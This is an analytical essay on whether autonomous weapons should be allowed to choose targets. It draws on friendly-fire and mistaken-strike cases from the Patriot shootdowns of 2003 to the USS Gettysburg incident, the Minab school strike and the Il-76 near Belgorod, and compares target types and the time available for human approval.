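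If an F/A-18 did fire, its pilot may have been close enough to see the targets. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes unverified footage that seems to show a shot within visual range. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a crew should first ask for a friendly code and, if there is no reply, identify the aircraft by eye. He added that even F-15s with their transponders off should not be attacked if they are just flying along.

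If one pilot made the same mistake three times, the cause was more likely expectation or procedure than a faulty sensor. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so the defenders were expecting more attackers. But this explanation rests on unofficial reports, and the F-15Es' own IFF may have been off or broken. *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, in New Lines, linked the case to AI, but if the press reports are right, a human pilot made the error.

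Even less is public about the F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. On 6 December, CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Slayton adds that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly. According to Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, an anonymous American official confirmed to the Associated Press that US forces had fired on it.

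CENTCOM has not said what type of aircraft fired, from what distance, or what anyone believed the target was. It did say that Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles at shipping and at American forces nearby. A full investigation is under way, and outsiders cannot determine the cause of the loss until its findings are released. The Pentagon has meanwhile announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", which does not indicate whose side the victim was on.

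None of the three cases is documented as a mistaken shot from beyond visual range. The Black Hawk pilots had flown past their targets, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close to his, and the distance in the Hormuz case is unknown. Long-range shots may be safer, perhaps because commanders authorise them more cautiously, or there may just have been few of them. Crews using surface-launched missiles fire at radar tracks much more often than pilots do, and their accidents show what can go wrong when a crew has only a track to go on.

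### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the American ground-based missile system, fires only when an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. He recounts that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

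Opponents of an exception for air combat fear this kind of spread from an easy setting to a harder one, although in this case both settings were in the air.

In March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew asked for an IFF reply, received none and fired, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, identified a long chain of causes:

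- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had little idea of what else was flying.
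- The planners who wrote the return route had not allowed for the position of the batteries.

A person decided to fire, after about a minute, but the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM's investigators found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The system's parameters were wrong for this war, and the lesson, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, is that automatic systems will work within the parameters people give them.

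Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone had double-checked, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode and already had a track, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile shot it down, killing the pilot.

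Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries' setting or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement, which Hawley considers unfair. If Hawley is right, nobody chose to fire, let alone chose the F/A-18, so the shot would count as delegated engagement by accident. The officer could not have identified the target because he did not know a missile was about to launch.

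The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns. It found that the encrypted IFF then in use had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war, and that a Patriot battery could be almost cut off from the rest of the air defence network. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army changed its training and added checks on decisions to fire, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

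The Defense Science Board also mentions an American aircraft that fired at a Patriot battery its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. A missile battery is as plainly military as a fighter, but the pilot was still wrong about which side it belonged to.

### An Indian helicopter and an American tanker

On 27 February 2019, during an air battle between India and Pakistan, an Indian missile crew at Srinagar shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter. Six airmen and a civilian on the ground died. That October, India's air force chief, Rakesh Bhadauria, acknowledged that an Indian missile had hit the helicopter and called it a big mistake. According to Indian press accounts of the inquiry, the helicopter's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been switched off, and coordination between the ground staff and the aircrew had broken down. The inquiry is not public, so these causes are less certain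 than the fact that an Indian missile hit the helicopter.

The American case of December 2024 is much better documented. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. Two Super Hornets were coming in to land on the carrier. The ship's crew mistook the first, which was serving as a tanker, for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

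Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the 152-page investigation that the Navy released a year later. Link 16, the data network that should have labelled the jets as friends, had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". The crew also wrongly believed that Link 16 and IFF were working. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the strike group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

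TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before it fired so that a helicopter could land, while a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command.

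The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means crew members challenging a mistake. It does not mention the equipment, although the investigation itself shows that a machine would have had the same broken IFF. Someone who read only the summary might therefore conclude that a machine would have avoided the accident.

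### Which failures a machine would share

| Case | Links that failed | Standing of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | IFF codes, shared tracks, procedure, expectation, visual recognition | Official investigations |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classification criteria, IFF, communications, routing, training | Official inquiry |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False radar track, a misunderstood setting, training | Hawley's account and an official review |
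| Mi-17, 2019 | IFF, coordination | Official admission; causes from the press |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | IFF, data link, expectation, training | Official investigation |
| F-15Es, March 2026 | Perhaps expectation or procedure | Official admission; details from the press |
| F-16, December 2026 | Unknown | Preliminary official finding |

The Black Hawk shootdown provides the best argument for a machine. Software that held fire after any valid encrypted reply, however brief, would have saved the helicopters, since the lead pilot remembered receiving one. It also would not have treated "Tally two" as confirmation of the helicopters' identity. On the Gettysburg, a program that counted every aircraft launched and recovered might have shown that some were still out, but only if the carrier's figures had reached it, and the data link kept failing that night.

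Most of the IFF failures would have affected a machine in the same way. A dead transponder, a code nobody loaded or a helicopter with its IFF switched off looks the same to a person and to software. Expectations would also affect a machine, because somebody has to tell it how many friendly aircraft to expect. If the crew of the Gettysburg had set those prior odds that night, they would have based them on their belief that everyone had landed. The software would then have rated each returning jet as more likely to be hostile than its lack of an IFF reply justified.

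The Patriot cases are stronger evidence against letting a machine decide to fire, because the system made the first mistake in both. An automatic launcher at full readiness would have fired at the false missile track without waiting for an order. Faster software would also have made the Tornado accident more likely, because the crew needed a few more seconds, in which the aircraft might have changed course. The crew fired partly to save themselves, so an uncrewed drone could have risked waiting, unless it was protecting a carrier or a town.

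The Gettysburg's IFF problem came from a software fault that the Navy later found across its surface fleet, an example of the shared fault that Scharre warned about. According to TWZ, more than 30 American warships had taken part in these operations. Only the Gettysburg is publicly known to have shot down an American jet. Other crews may have noticed the fault and worked around it, or perhaps they had no friendly jets landing during an attack. If the ships had been choosing targets automatically, they could not have relied on their crews to suspect that something was wrong.

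People can also repeat a mistake quickly. The Gettysburg's crew fired twice within about a minute, and one Kuwaiti pilot may have fired three times. A person can react to a call of "Stop shooting at us", which a machine probably could not do unless its designers had provided for it. But the strike group responded slowly, so this advantage may be small in practice.

### Why a list of accidents gives no rate

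The rate of mistaken Patriot shootdowns depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement, per flight or per observation. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counts 41,000 coalition flights, which gives about one shootdown for every 20,000. It also estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation may have been around one in a million.

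All three figures are based on the same two accidents. For a commander, the 18 percent measures how often the system was wrong when it fired, though 11 engagements are too few for a reliable estimate. A pilot planning a flight would care more about the one in 20,000, but many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk was higher for those that did.

With only nine real missiles among 41,000 flights, the computer also needed to be extremely accurate. If it had wrongly classified just one flight in 4,500 as a missile, which a designer could call an excellent error rate, it would have produced about nine false alarms, and about half of all its alarms would have been false.

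For most of the other cases, an error rate can't be calculated because the number of encounters is unknown. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said American forces had carried out 2,000 strikes by 3 March 2026. But, as with the airliners, calculating a rate would require the number of times Kuwaiti pilots met American aircraft and correctly held fire. Near misses also go unreported, and the public knows about the second missile from the Gettysburg largely because the first one hit.

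The 1991 Gulf War allows a rough comparison of air and ground combat. The Pentagon counted 28 friendly-fire incidents involving US forces. Sixteen were between ground units and nine were air attacks on ground forces. These 25 incidents killed 35 Americans, almost a quarter of those who died in battle. None of the 28 was an air-to-air shootdown. This supports the view that air combat is the easier case, but American forces fought far more engagements on the ground and destroyed only 41 Iraqi aircraft in the air. Even if one in 14 air-to-air engagements had been against a friendly aircraft, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 41.

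An air force could start collecting figures for machines by running the targeting software, disconnected from the weapons, on crewed fighters and recording each time it would have fired. Each patrol would add to the counts of friendly aircraft the software correctly left alone and those it would have attacked. But ordinary patrols would include few broken transponders and hardly any real enemies, so a good peacetime record could be a poor guide to how the software would perform at the start of a war.

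## Easy and hard targets in each domain

Counts of mistakes in the air and on the ground, such as the Pentagon's for 1991, combine targets that have little in common. Some targets also move between the domains. A bomber is a ground target while parked at its base and an air target once it takes off. Its legal status is the same in both places, and it is if anything easier to recognise when parked, so anyone who would let a machine attack it in flight has little reason to forbid the same attack on the ground. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers on their airfields with small drones hidden in lorries bound for places deep inside Russia. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost contact with their operators and used AI to finish the mission along routes planned beforehand.

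A rule that allowed autonomous engagement of aircraft but not of ground targets would be easy to follow and to check, because it is usually obvious whether a target is flying. But it would let a machine shoot at a transport aircraft carrying prisoners and forbid it to fire on a tank in an empty desert. The domain matters only because it tends to go with other things, such as how many civilians are nearby and whether a target's appearance reveals its status, and these vary a great deal within each domain.

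### What goes wrong in ground strikes

Ground targets are hard mostly when their status depends on something a sensor can't measure, such as what people use a building for, or whether a man without a uniform is taking part in the fighting. Many things that arouse suspicion, like loading containers into a car, are usually innocent. Hard targets are also often in places where other people live.

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 began when a strike cell in Qatar misread a civilian's conduct. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the cell was looking for the next attacker. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the cell mistook an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, for a possible attacker and tracked his car around the city. The missile killed ten civilians,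 including seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" during eight hours of surveillance, according to The Intercept (2021). Once the team suspected Ahmadi, his errands looked like preparations for an attack. Said found no violation of the law of war, but Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) notes that his full report is classified, so outsiders can't check his reasoning. Video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters the team "100% did not pick up on the child", according to CBS News.

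The team had a long, detailed camera view, which pilots fighting beyond visual range lack, but still reached the wrong conclusion. Software that looks for people in video might well have noticed the child in time, but it could hardly have corrected the team's suspicion about Ahmadi, because image recognition doesn't reveal why a man is loading his car.

The mistake in Minab, in southern Iran, concerned a building and was years old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission put the deaths at more than 150, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there has been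 no final accounting.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A fence had separated the school from the base since at least 2016. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on American media, says that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Three people told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

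The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so these details come from officials talking to journalists. The UN mission published its findings and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or blast from an attack on the base. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

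Officials also blamed overreliance on AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, built into Palantir's Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Officers created the coordinates, and none of these accounts establishes that the software proposed the school, so there is no evidence that engagement was delegated. But 凤凰网 reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. People may have skipped a legally required check because they assumed the software was doing it.

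A machine choosing targets from the same database would have hit the same building. It might not have attacked if it had also compared the database with a recent satellite image, because image software can detect inconsistencies such as a football pitch beside a supposed naval building.

People can also attack the wrong building when they know which one they want. In October 2015 the crew of an American AC-130 gunship was supporting Afghan troops in Kunduz and looking for a government compound that the Taliban had seized. A missile threat had pushed the aircraft away from its usual orbit, and the coordinates the crew had received seemed to point to an open field. The crew searched for a building that matched a verbal description of the compound and settled on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. When the aircraft moved back, the coordinates lined up with the correct building, but the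 crew kept the hospital as the target and killed 42 people. The hospital was on a no-strike list that the crew had not loaded.

Software that kept to the coordinates or had the no-strike list would have spared the hospital in Kunduz. Kunduz is therefore much better evidence for autonomous engagement than Kabul or Minab, because the information needed to avoid the mistake was already in the data.

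### Civilian deaths in ground strikes

The monitoring group Airwars estimated in 2021 that American air strikes had killed at least 22,000 civilians, and perhaps as many as 48,000, in the 20 years after the September 2001 attacks. It counted more than 91,000 strikes, so roughly one civilian died for every two to four strikes. These estimates are rough. For the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition admitted to about 1,400 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 8,000. According to the Geneva rights group GICJ, a speaker told the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026 that American and Israeli strikes in Iran had already killed more than a thousand civilians.

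The six airliner shootdowns killed 1,179 people in about half a century, but the death totals can't establish that attacking ground targets is at least 20 times as dangerous to civilians as attacking aircraft. Forces have attacked ground targets far more often, and nobody has a count of shots at aircraft to compare with the 91,000 strikes. Four of the six airliners were also hit from a ship or the ground, so the shootdowns don't measure the danger from fighters.

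The two totals also cover different kinds of death. Every airliner on the list was the wrong target, but the ground figures include people killed near a correctly chosen target, sometimes in attacks that lawyers would call proportionate. Airliner deaths are also easier to count because airlines keep passenger lists, while monitors of ground strikes have to piece together local reports, hospital records and photographs, often years later.

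### Radars and tanks

An air-defence radar that is transmitting is in some ways an easier target than a fighter, because it has to give out a recognisable signal to work. Missiles have homed in on such signals since the mid-1960s, when American crews began firing the Shrike in Vietnam. The seeker of a radar-homing missile is a radio receiver with several antennas. It works out a pulse's direction from slight differences in how the pulse reaches each antenna, and it can compare the frequency and timing of the pulses with those of the radars it is meant to attack.

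The Shrike could not home in on a radar after the crew switched it off. The HARM, which replaced it in the 1980s, can keep flying towards the radar's last known position, and a pilot can fire it at a suspected site before the radar there is switched on. Britain's ALARM, now retired, could climb and hang under a parachute until a radar below started transmitting, and the Harpy can search for hours.

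The person who launches a Harpy can't point to the radar it will hit, so launching one counts as delegated engagement under the same test used for an armed patrol over a box of airspace. Armed forces have had the Harpy for about three decades, and they use it against ground targets. Supporters of an exception for air combat rarely mention it, although it is their best precedent for a machine that searches for and selects its own targets.

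A radar's signal identifies the type of radar but not its owner. In 2003 an American pilot attacked an American Patriot battery with a HARM. In 1991 a HARM fired by an American F-4G reportedly homed in on the tail-gun radar of an American B-52 and damaged the aircraft, although the missile was designed for ground targets.

If an enemy sets up the same radar beside a hospital, its signal is just as clear to the seeker, which receives nothing from the hospital, but an attack is likely to do much more harm. An enemy may choose such a site to deter attacks. In March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, accused Iran of moving rocket launchers close to schools and hospitals to protect the launchers from attack, WHYY reported, though he didn't connect this with the school in Minab.

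The radar's crew can also make the missile miss by switching the radar off. If they do this when the missile is 10 kilometres away, and its last measurement of their direction was wrong by one degree, it will land about 175 metres to one side. In the desert that only wastes a missile, but in a town it could destroy a hospital ward. During the Kosovo war in 1999, a stray HARM flew into Bulgaria and hit a house on the edge of Sofia. Newer versions have satellite navigation, so aircrews can confine them to a chosen area. This would prevent a miss like the one in Sofia, but would do little to protect a hospital across the road from the target.

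A fighter can fly over a hospital, but it will be somewhere else a second later, so an attacker can often wait. A radar may stay in one place for weeks, which at least gives a person time to check the surroundings and approve it as a target in advance, unless it is on a truck that can move and set up again within minutes.

Schmitt and Thurnher's imagined example of tanks in a remote desert has a real counterpart. In September 2011, British Tornado crews in Libya fired more than 20 Brimstone missiles at an armoured column near Sebha, in the Sahara. In the mode they used, each missile searches ahead with its own radar for echoes that resemble armoured vehicles and picks one. The crews chose the column but not the vehicle each missile would hit, so they delegated a small part of the selection. Near civilians, British crews generally used a version that follows a laser, so that a person chose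 the vehicle and could steer the missile away.

Few civilians are at risk in a desert, but it can still be hard to tell whose vehicles are there. In February 1991, two American A-10 pilots destroyed two British armoured vehicles in the Iraqi desert and killed nine soldiers. There were no civilians to confuse the pilots, but the vehicles had no equivalent of an IFF transponder. Tank crews can also abandon their vehicles or stand beside them with their hands up, and a missile that searches for metal will not detect either.

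Tanks are a much harder target for software where there is cover. In Air Force Times, a Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Both the software and the methods of hiding from it have probably improved since then.

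### Attack drones and light aircraft

Attack drones are the most defensible targets for autonomous engagement in either domain. Nobody is aboard, so the objection to a machine choosing to kill a person doesn't apply to the target itself. A drone on its way to a power station can't surrender, and whether it is a lawful target doesn't depend on its past conduct. Mistakes often do little harm, because if the target turns out to be a decoy, the defender has wasted one interceptor. Attack drones are also common; by Ukraine's count, Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones in 2025, many of them decoys.

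Ukraine began using interceptor drones in large numbers that year. These are small, fast aircraft that ram an attack drone or explode beside it. Usually, a radar operator directs a pilot, who flies the interceptor by video until the attack drone appears on the screen. On some models the pilot then marks the target, and software homes in on it over the last few hundred metres, much as an AIM-120 does in the final seconds of its flight. The American-made Merops, which Poland and Romania began to adopt in late 2025, can use its own software to close in on a drone when jamming has cut the interceptor's communications. Anduril's Anvil flies itself to a target that ground sensors have found and sends back pictures so that an operator can confirm the target before the collision.

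By 2026 several manufacturers were advertising interceptors that need no pilot. Advertisements are poor evidence of what soldiers allow the interceptors to do, and they tend to be unclear about whether an interceptor only flies to an assigned drone or also chooses which drone to chase. Manufacturers also say little about how often their software picks the wrong object.

Light aircraft should be the greatest concern, because radar alone may not distinguish them from the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone. The Geran cruises at about 180 kilometres per hour, an ordinary speed for a small propeller aeroplane. The Lithuanian fighter that nearly fired on an ultralight had faced this problem. A camera helps a lot, because a Geran is a small triangle with no tail or cockpit.

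Some attack drones are converted light aircraft. Ukraine has modified A-22 ultralights to fly without a pilot and carry explosives, and used at least one to attack a site in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres away, in April 2024. From outside, a converted A-22 looks much like a crewed one. Ukrainian crews have also hunted Russian drones from the Yak-52, a propeller-driven trainer, so a slow aircraft close to an attack drone may be a friendly one chasing it.

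Unlike a missile, an interceptor drone can approach slowly enough to check its target. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres per hour behind a drone doing 180 closes the gap at about 33 metres per second. If its camera can make out the target's shape from 300 metres, the software has nine seconds to look for a cockpit or a tail and turn away. An air force could program it to break off whenever it detected either. Some attack drones converted from ultralights would then get through. That would be acceptable over Lithuania on a sunny Saturday, when nearly every small, slow track is a recreational aircraft, but a commander might not accept it over Ukraine, where civil flying has stopped.

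Shooting down a Geran drone may drop wreckage and 50 kilograms or more of explosive on people below. Since the drone was going to explode somewhere anyway, this risk usually affects where to intercept it rather than whether to.

### The Il-76 near Belgorod

A transport aircraft can be a far harder target to judge than a fighter, even when everyone agrees on what it is. On 24 January 2024 an Il-76, a large Russian military transport, crashed in Russia's Belgorod region, near the Ukrainian border. Russia said the plane was carrying 65 captured Ukrainian soldiers to a prisoner exchange, along with six crew and three escorts, and that everyone aboard had died. It also said Ukrainian forces had fired two missiles from the Kharkiv region (The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Kyiv Shot Down Plane Carrying Ukrainian POWs* (2024)). Ukraine replied in general terms that military targets are legitimate.

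The fullest public inquiry is *A year of silence* (2025) by the Media Initiative for Human Rights, a Ukrainian group that interviewed about four dozen witnesses and experts. It found little doubt that a missile brought down the Il-76. Flight-tracking data did not show the plane that morning, so its transponder was most likely off. Ukrainian media initially reported, citing General Staff sources, that it was carrying missiles for S-300 launchers. Russia had fired such missiles at Kharkiv the day before, killing 11 people.

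Recognition software would have correctly identified this aircraft as an enemy military transport, but it could not have determined who was in the hold.

It is still uncertain whether the prisoners were on board. Russia returned 62 bodies in November 2024 that could have come from the crash, and by early January investigators had DNA matches for more than fifty. Freed prisoners who had been on another aircraft that day remembered their guards shouting that Ukraine had shot down a plane with prisoners aboard. This evidence makes Russia's account more plausible, but Russia controlled the bodies and the crash site, and no independent commission examined the wreckage. The Media Initiative still would not say that prisoners had been on board, which was its main conclusion according to Interfax-Ukraine's *MIHR investigation into crash of Il-76 over Belgorod* (2025).

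The governments also disagree about what the people who fired could have known. Ukrainian military intelligence confirmed that an exchange was due that day, but said Russia had not told it to keep the airspace near Belgorod safe. The Investigative Committee of Russia says Ukraine's military leaders knew that prisoners would reach the exchange point that day. Both statements could be true, because Ukraine's military leaders could have known the day and the border crossing without knowing which aircraft the prisoners were on.

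The mother of one prisoner told the Media Initiative that her son's unit had phoned the evening before to say he would be in Ukraine the next day. So at least some Ukrainian officers knew that prisoners were being moved, just as somebody in Iran's chain of command had known that PS752 was about to leave Tehran. A person at a missile battery who had heard about the exchange might have asked how the prisoners were travelling. A machine would have held fire only if somebody had used that knowledge to give it an instruction, such as not to fire on large transports near Belgorod until the evening. If that were a standing rule, Russia would be tempted to use such transports to fly in missiles whenever an exchange was due.

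A military transport may be a bad target because it is carrying prisoners or civilians. In August 2021 an American C-17, plainly a military aircraft, flew 823 evacuees out of Kabul. Unlike a transport, a fighter has only one or two seats, so an attacker who has identified it also knows roughly how many people will die and that they are almost certainly combatants.

### Six targets compared

In this grid, 0 means a feature favours delegation, 1 means it is mixed, and 2 means it counts against delegation. The scores are rough judgements that assume an open war, no civil air traffic, and a desert without settlements.

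| Target | Civilians nearby | Clarity of signature | People aboard or inside | Dependence on context | Chance to abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone, met by an interceptor drone | 1 (people below) | 1 (may resemble a light aircraft) | 0 (nobody) | 0 (low) | 0 (good until the last seconds) |
| Fighter beyond visual range | 0 (few) | 1 (both sides may fly it) | 1 (one or two crew) | 1 (depends on owner) | 2 (missile continues alone) |
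| Military transport aircraft | 0 (few) | 1 (may resemble an airliner) | 2 (unknown passengers) | 2 (prisoners, evacuees) | 2 (missile continues alone) |
| Transmitting radar in open country | 0 (few) | 1 (type clear, owner less so) | 1 (crew) | 1 (may move near civilians) | 2 (most missiles continue alone) |
| Armoured column in empty desert | 0 (few) | 1 (no IFF) | 1 (crews) | 1 (may have surrendered) | 1 (good with a laser-guided missile) |
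| Building in a town | 2 (many) | 2 (appearance says little) | 2 (unknown) | 2 (depends on current use) | 1 (only if someone is watching) |

Comparing the targets one feature at a time is safer than adding up each row, because a good chance to abort doesn't make up for a building full of children. The fighter does no better than the armoured column on any of the five features and worse on one, so someone who would let a machine choose which enemy fighters to attack needs a further reason for refusing to let it choose which tanks to attack in the desert. Identification friend or foe (IFF) could be that reason for an air force confident that its own transponders work.

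The general claim about air and ground holds as a claim about how common the targets in each row are. Armies spend much of their time fighting in and around towns, and few wars are fought mainly between tanks in deserts like the Sahara. In the air over Ukraine, most targets are uncrewed. A different war could change that balance, and conditions can change the scores within a single day. Reopening the airspace to airliners would raise the first score for both crewed aircraft. Moving the radar next to a hospital would raise its first score from 0 to 2, but a weapon that finds the radar by its signal would not detect the change.

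## Whether there is time for a person to approve the shot

A pilot who has launched a missile at a distant fighter has little chance of stopping it, so a person has to catch most mistakes before the launch. A long-range fight usually leaves more time to do this than a dogfight or an attack by a missile. People who favour delegation often say that air combat moves too fast for a person to check each shot, and they are right about some kinds of air combat.

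### A hundred seconds

Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other at 300 metres per second each, so the gap between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. One pilot's radar detects the other aircraft at 100 kilometres, and the pilot's missile can reach it from 40 kilometres. They close those 60 kilometres in 100 seconds. If the pilot starts a 10-second approval only at launch range, the other aircraft will be 6 kilometres closer when the missile launches. If the software prompts the pilot at 46 kilometres instead, the approval doesn't delay the shot. These are round, illustrative figures, and real pilots rarely fly straight at an enemy for that long.

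Those 6 kilometres matter most against an opponent whose aircraft fire without human approval. If missiles average 1,000 metres per second, the opponent's missile, launched at 40 kilometres, arrives after about 31 seconds. The missile delayed for approval has less distance to cover, so it arrives only about 5 seconds later. If a missile needs corrections from its launching aircraft until it is 10 kilometres from the target, the aircraft that waited for approval can finish sending them about two seconds before it is hit. Both aircraft would probably be lost, which an air force might accept if its own aircraft had no pilot. A 30-second approval would be much worse, because the aircraft would launch less than a second before the enemy's missile arrived.

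| Situation | Time available | Effect of a 10-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depot | Hours or days | None |
| Fighter detected at 100 km | 100 seconds before launch range | None, if the request comes early |
| Fighter detected at 50 km | 17 seconds before launch range | Leaves 7 seconds for everything else |
| Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 25 km | 28 seconds before impact | Takes more than a third of the time |
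| Close dogfight | Perhaps a second or two per chance to fire | The chance has gone |

The premise that air combat moves too fast for a person to approve the shot is strong for dogfights and missile defence, but fairly weak for the long-range fights in which people most often propose delegating that decision to a machine.

### More time, but weaker evidence

A pilot has more time to approve a shot when the target is far away, but the evidence identifying it is also weaker. The power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the echo from an aircraft at 100 kilometres is about 39 times weaker than at 40. Software that recognises an aircraft from its echo does much worse when the signal is weak, as Xia and colleagues found when they added noise. A request at 100 kilometres would give the pilot plenty of time to decide, but the classification would not yet be very reliable.

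Waiting for a picture would solve that problem but take too long. The telescope on later F-4Es could identify fighters at about 18 kilometres. Flying from 40 kilometres to 18 takes about 36 seconds, and the enemy's missile takes only 31.

In short-range air defence, by contrast, the operator can get a good picture of the target but has hardly any time to look at it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes the maker of the Crotale missile system as saying that its infrared camera lets an operator tell a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one, whereas radar shows little more than whether an aircraft is following its flight plan. But in automatic mode the Crotale takes only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

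A pilot can still use 100 seconds to ask a controller what else is flying, since the answer doesn't depend on the radar echo. The generals on Sakhalin and the crew of the Gettysburg needed that kind of information. The time is therefore most useful when the pilot has someone to ask.

Uncrewed aircraft flying ahead can add to that time. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, which promotes the work of the drone maker General Atomics, describes a scenario in which drones detect hostile fighters climbing away from their own coast and alert a pilot far behind. The pilot has time to consult the rules of engagement or a higher authority before authorising the drones to fire. A fighter detected 250 kilometres from the pilot's aircraft would take almost six minutes to come within 40. But if the drone fires the shot, the time available depends on the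 drone's own distance from the enemy. A fighter 50 kilometres from the drone would come within 40 in 17 seconds, however far back the pilot is.

### What takes the time away

Stealthy aircraft reduce the time by reflecting less of the radar's energy. Under the same fourth-power rule, a radar's detection range halves when an aircraft reflects a sixteenth as much. In the example, that leaves 17 seconds instead of 100. Byrnes saw this as the main purpose of stealth in his imaginary FQ-X, which was meant to "defeat the operator's decision cycle first and missile-guidance systems second".

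Letting software approve the shot could save the 10 seconds that a person needs, but it would not make the identification more reliable, because the software would have no better evidence than the person. Late detection also leaves the software less time to collect readings, and a stealthy aircraft returns a weaker radar echo.

A pilot can also run out of time because there are too many targets. Ten approvals of 10 seconds each would fill the 100 seconds, and the pilot also has to fly an aircraft. When Frank Kendall was Air Force secretary, he spoke of using automation and human supervision to manage hundreds of aircraft and their weapons against hundreds of targets (Defense Daily's *Automation Critical In Managing Future Fight, Kendall Says*). At 10 seconds each, one person would need 33 minutes to approve 200 shots. Twenty people could do it in 100 seconds, but they would need working links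 to the drones.

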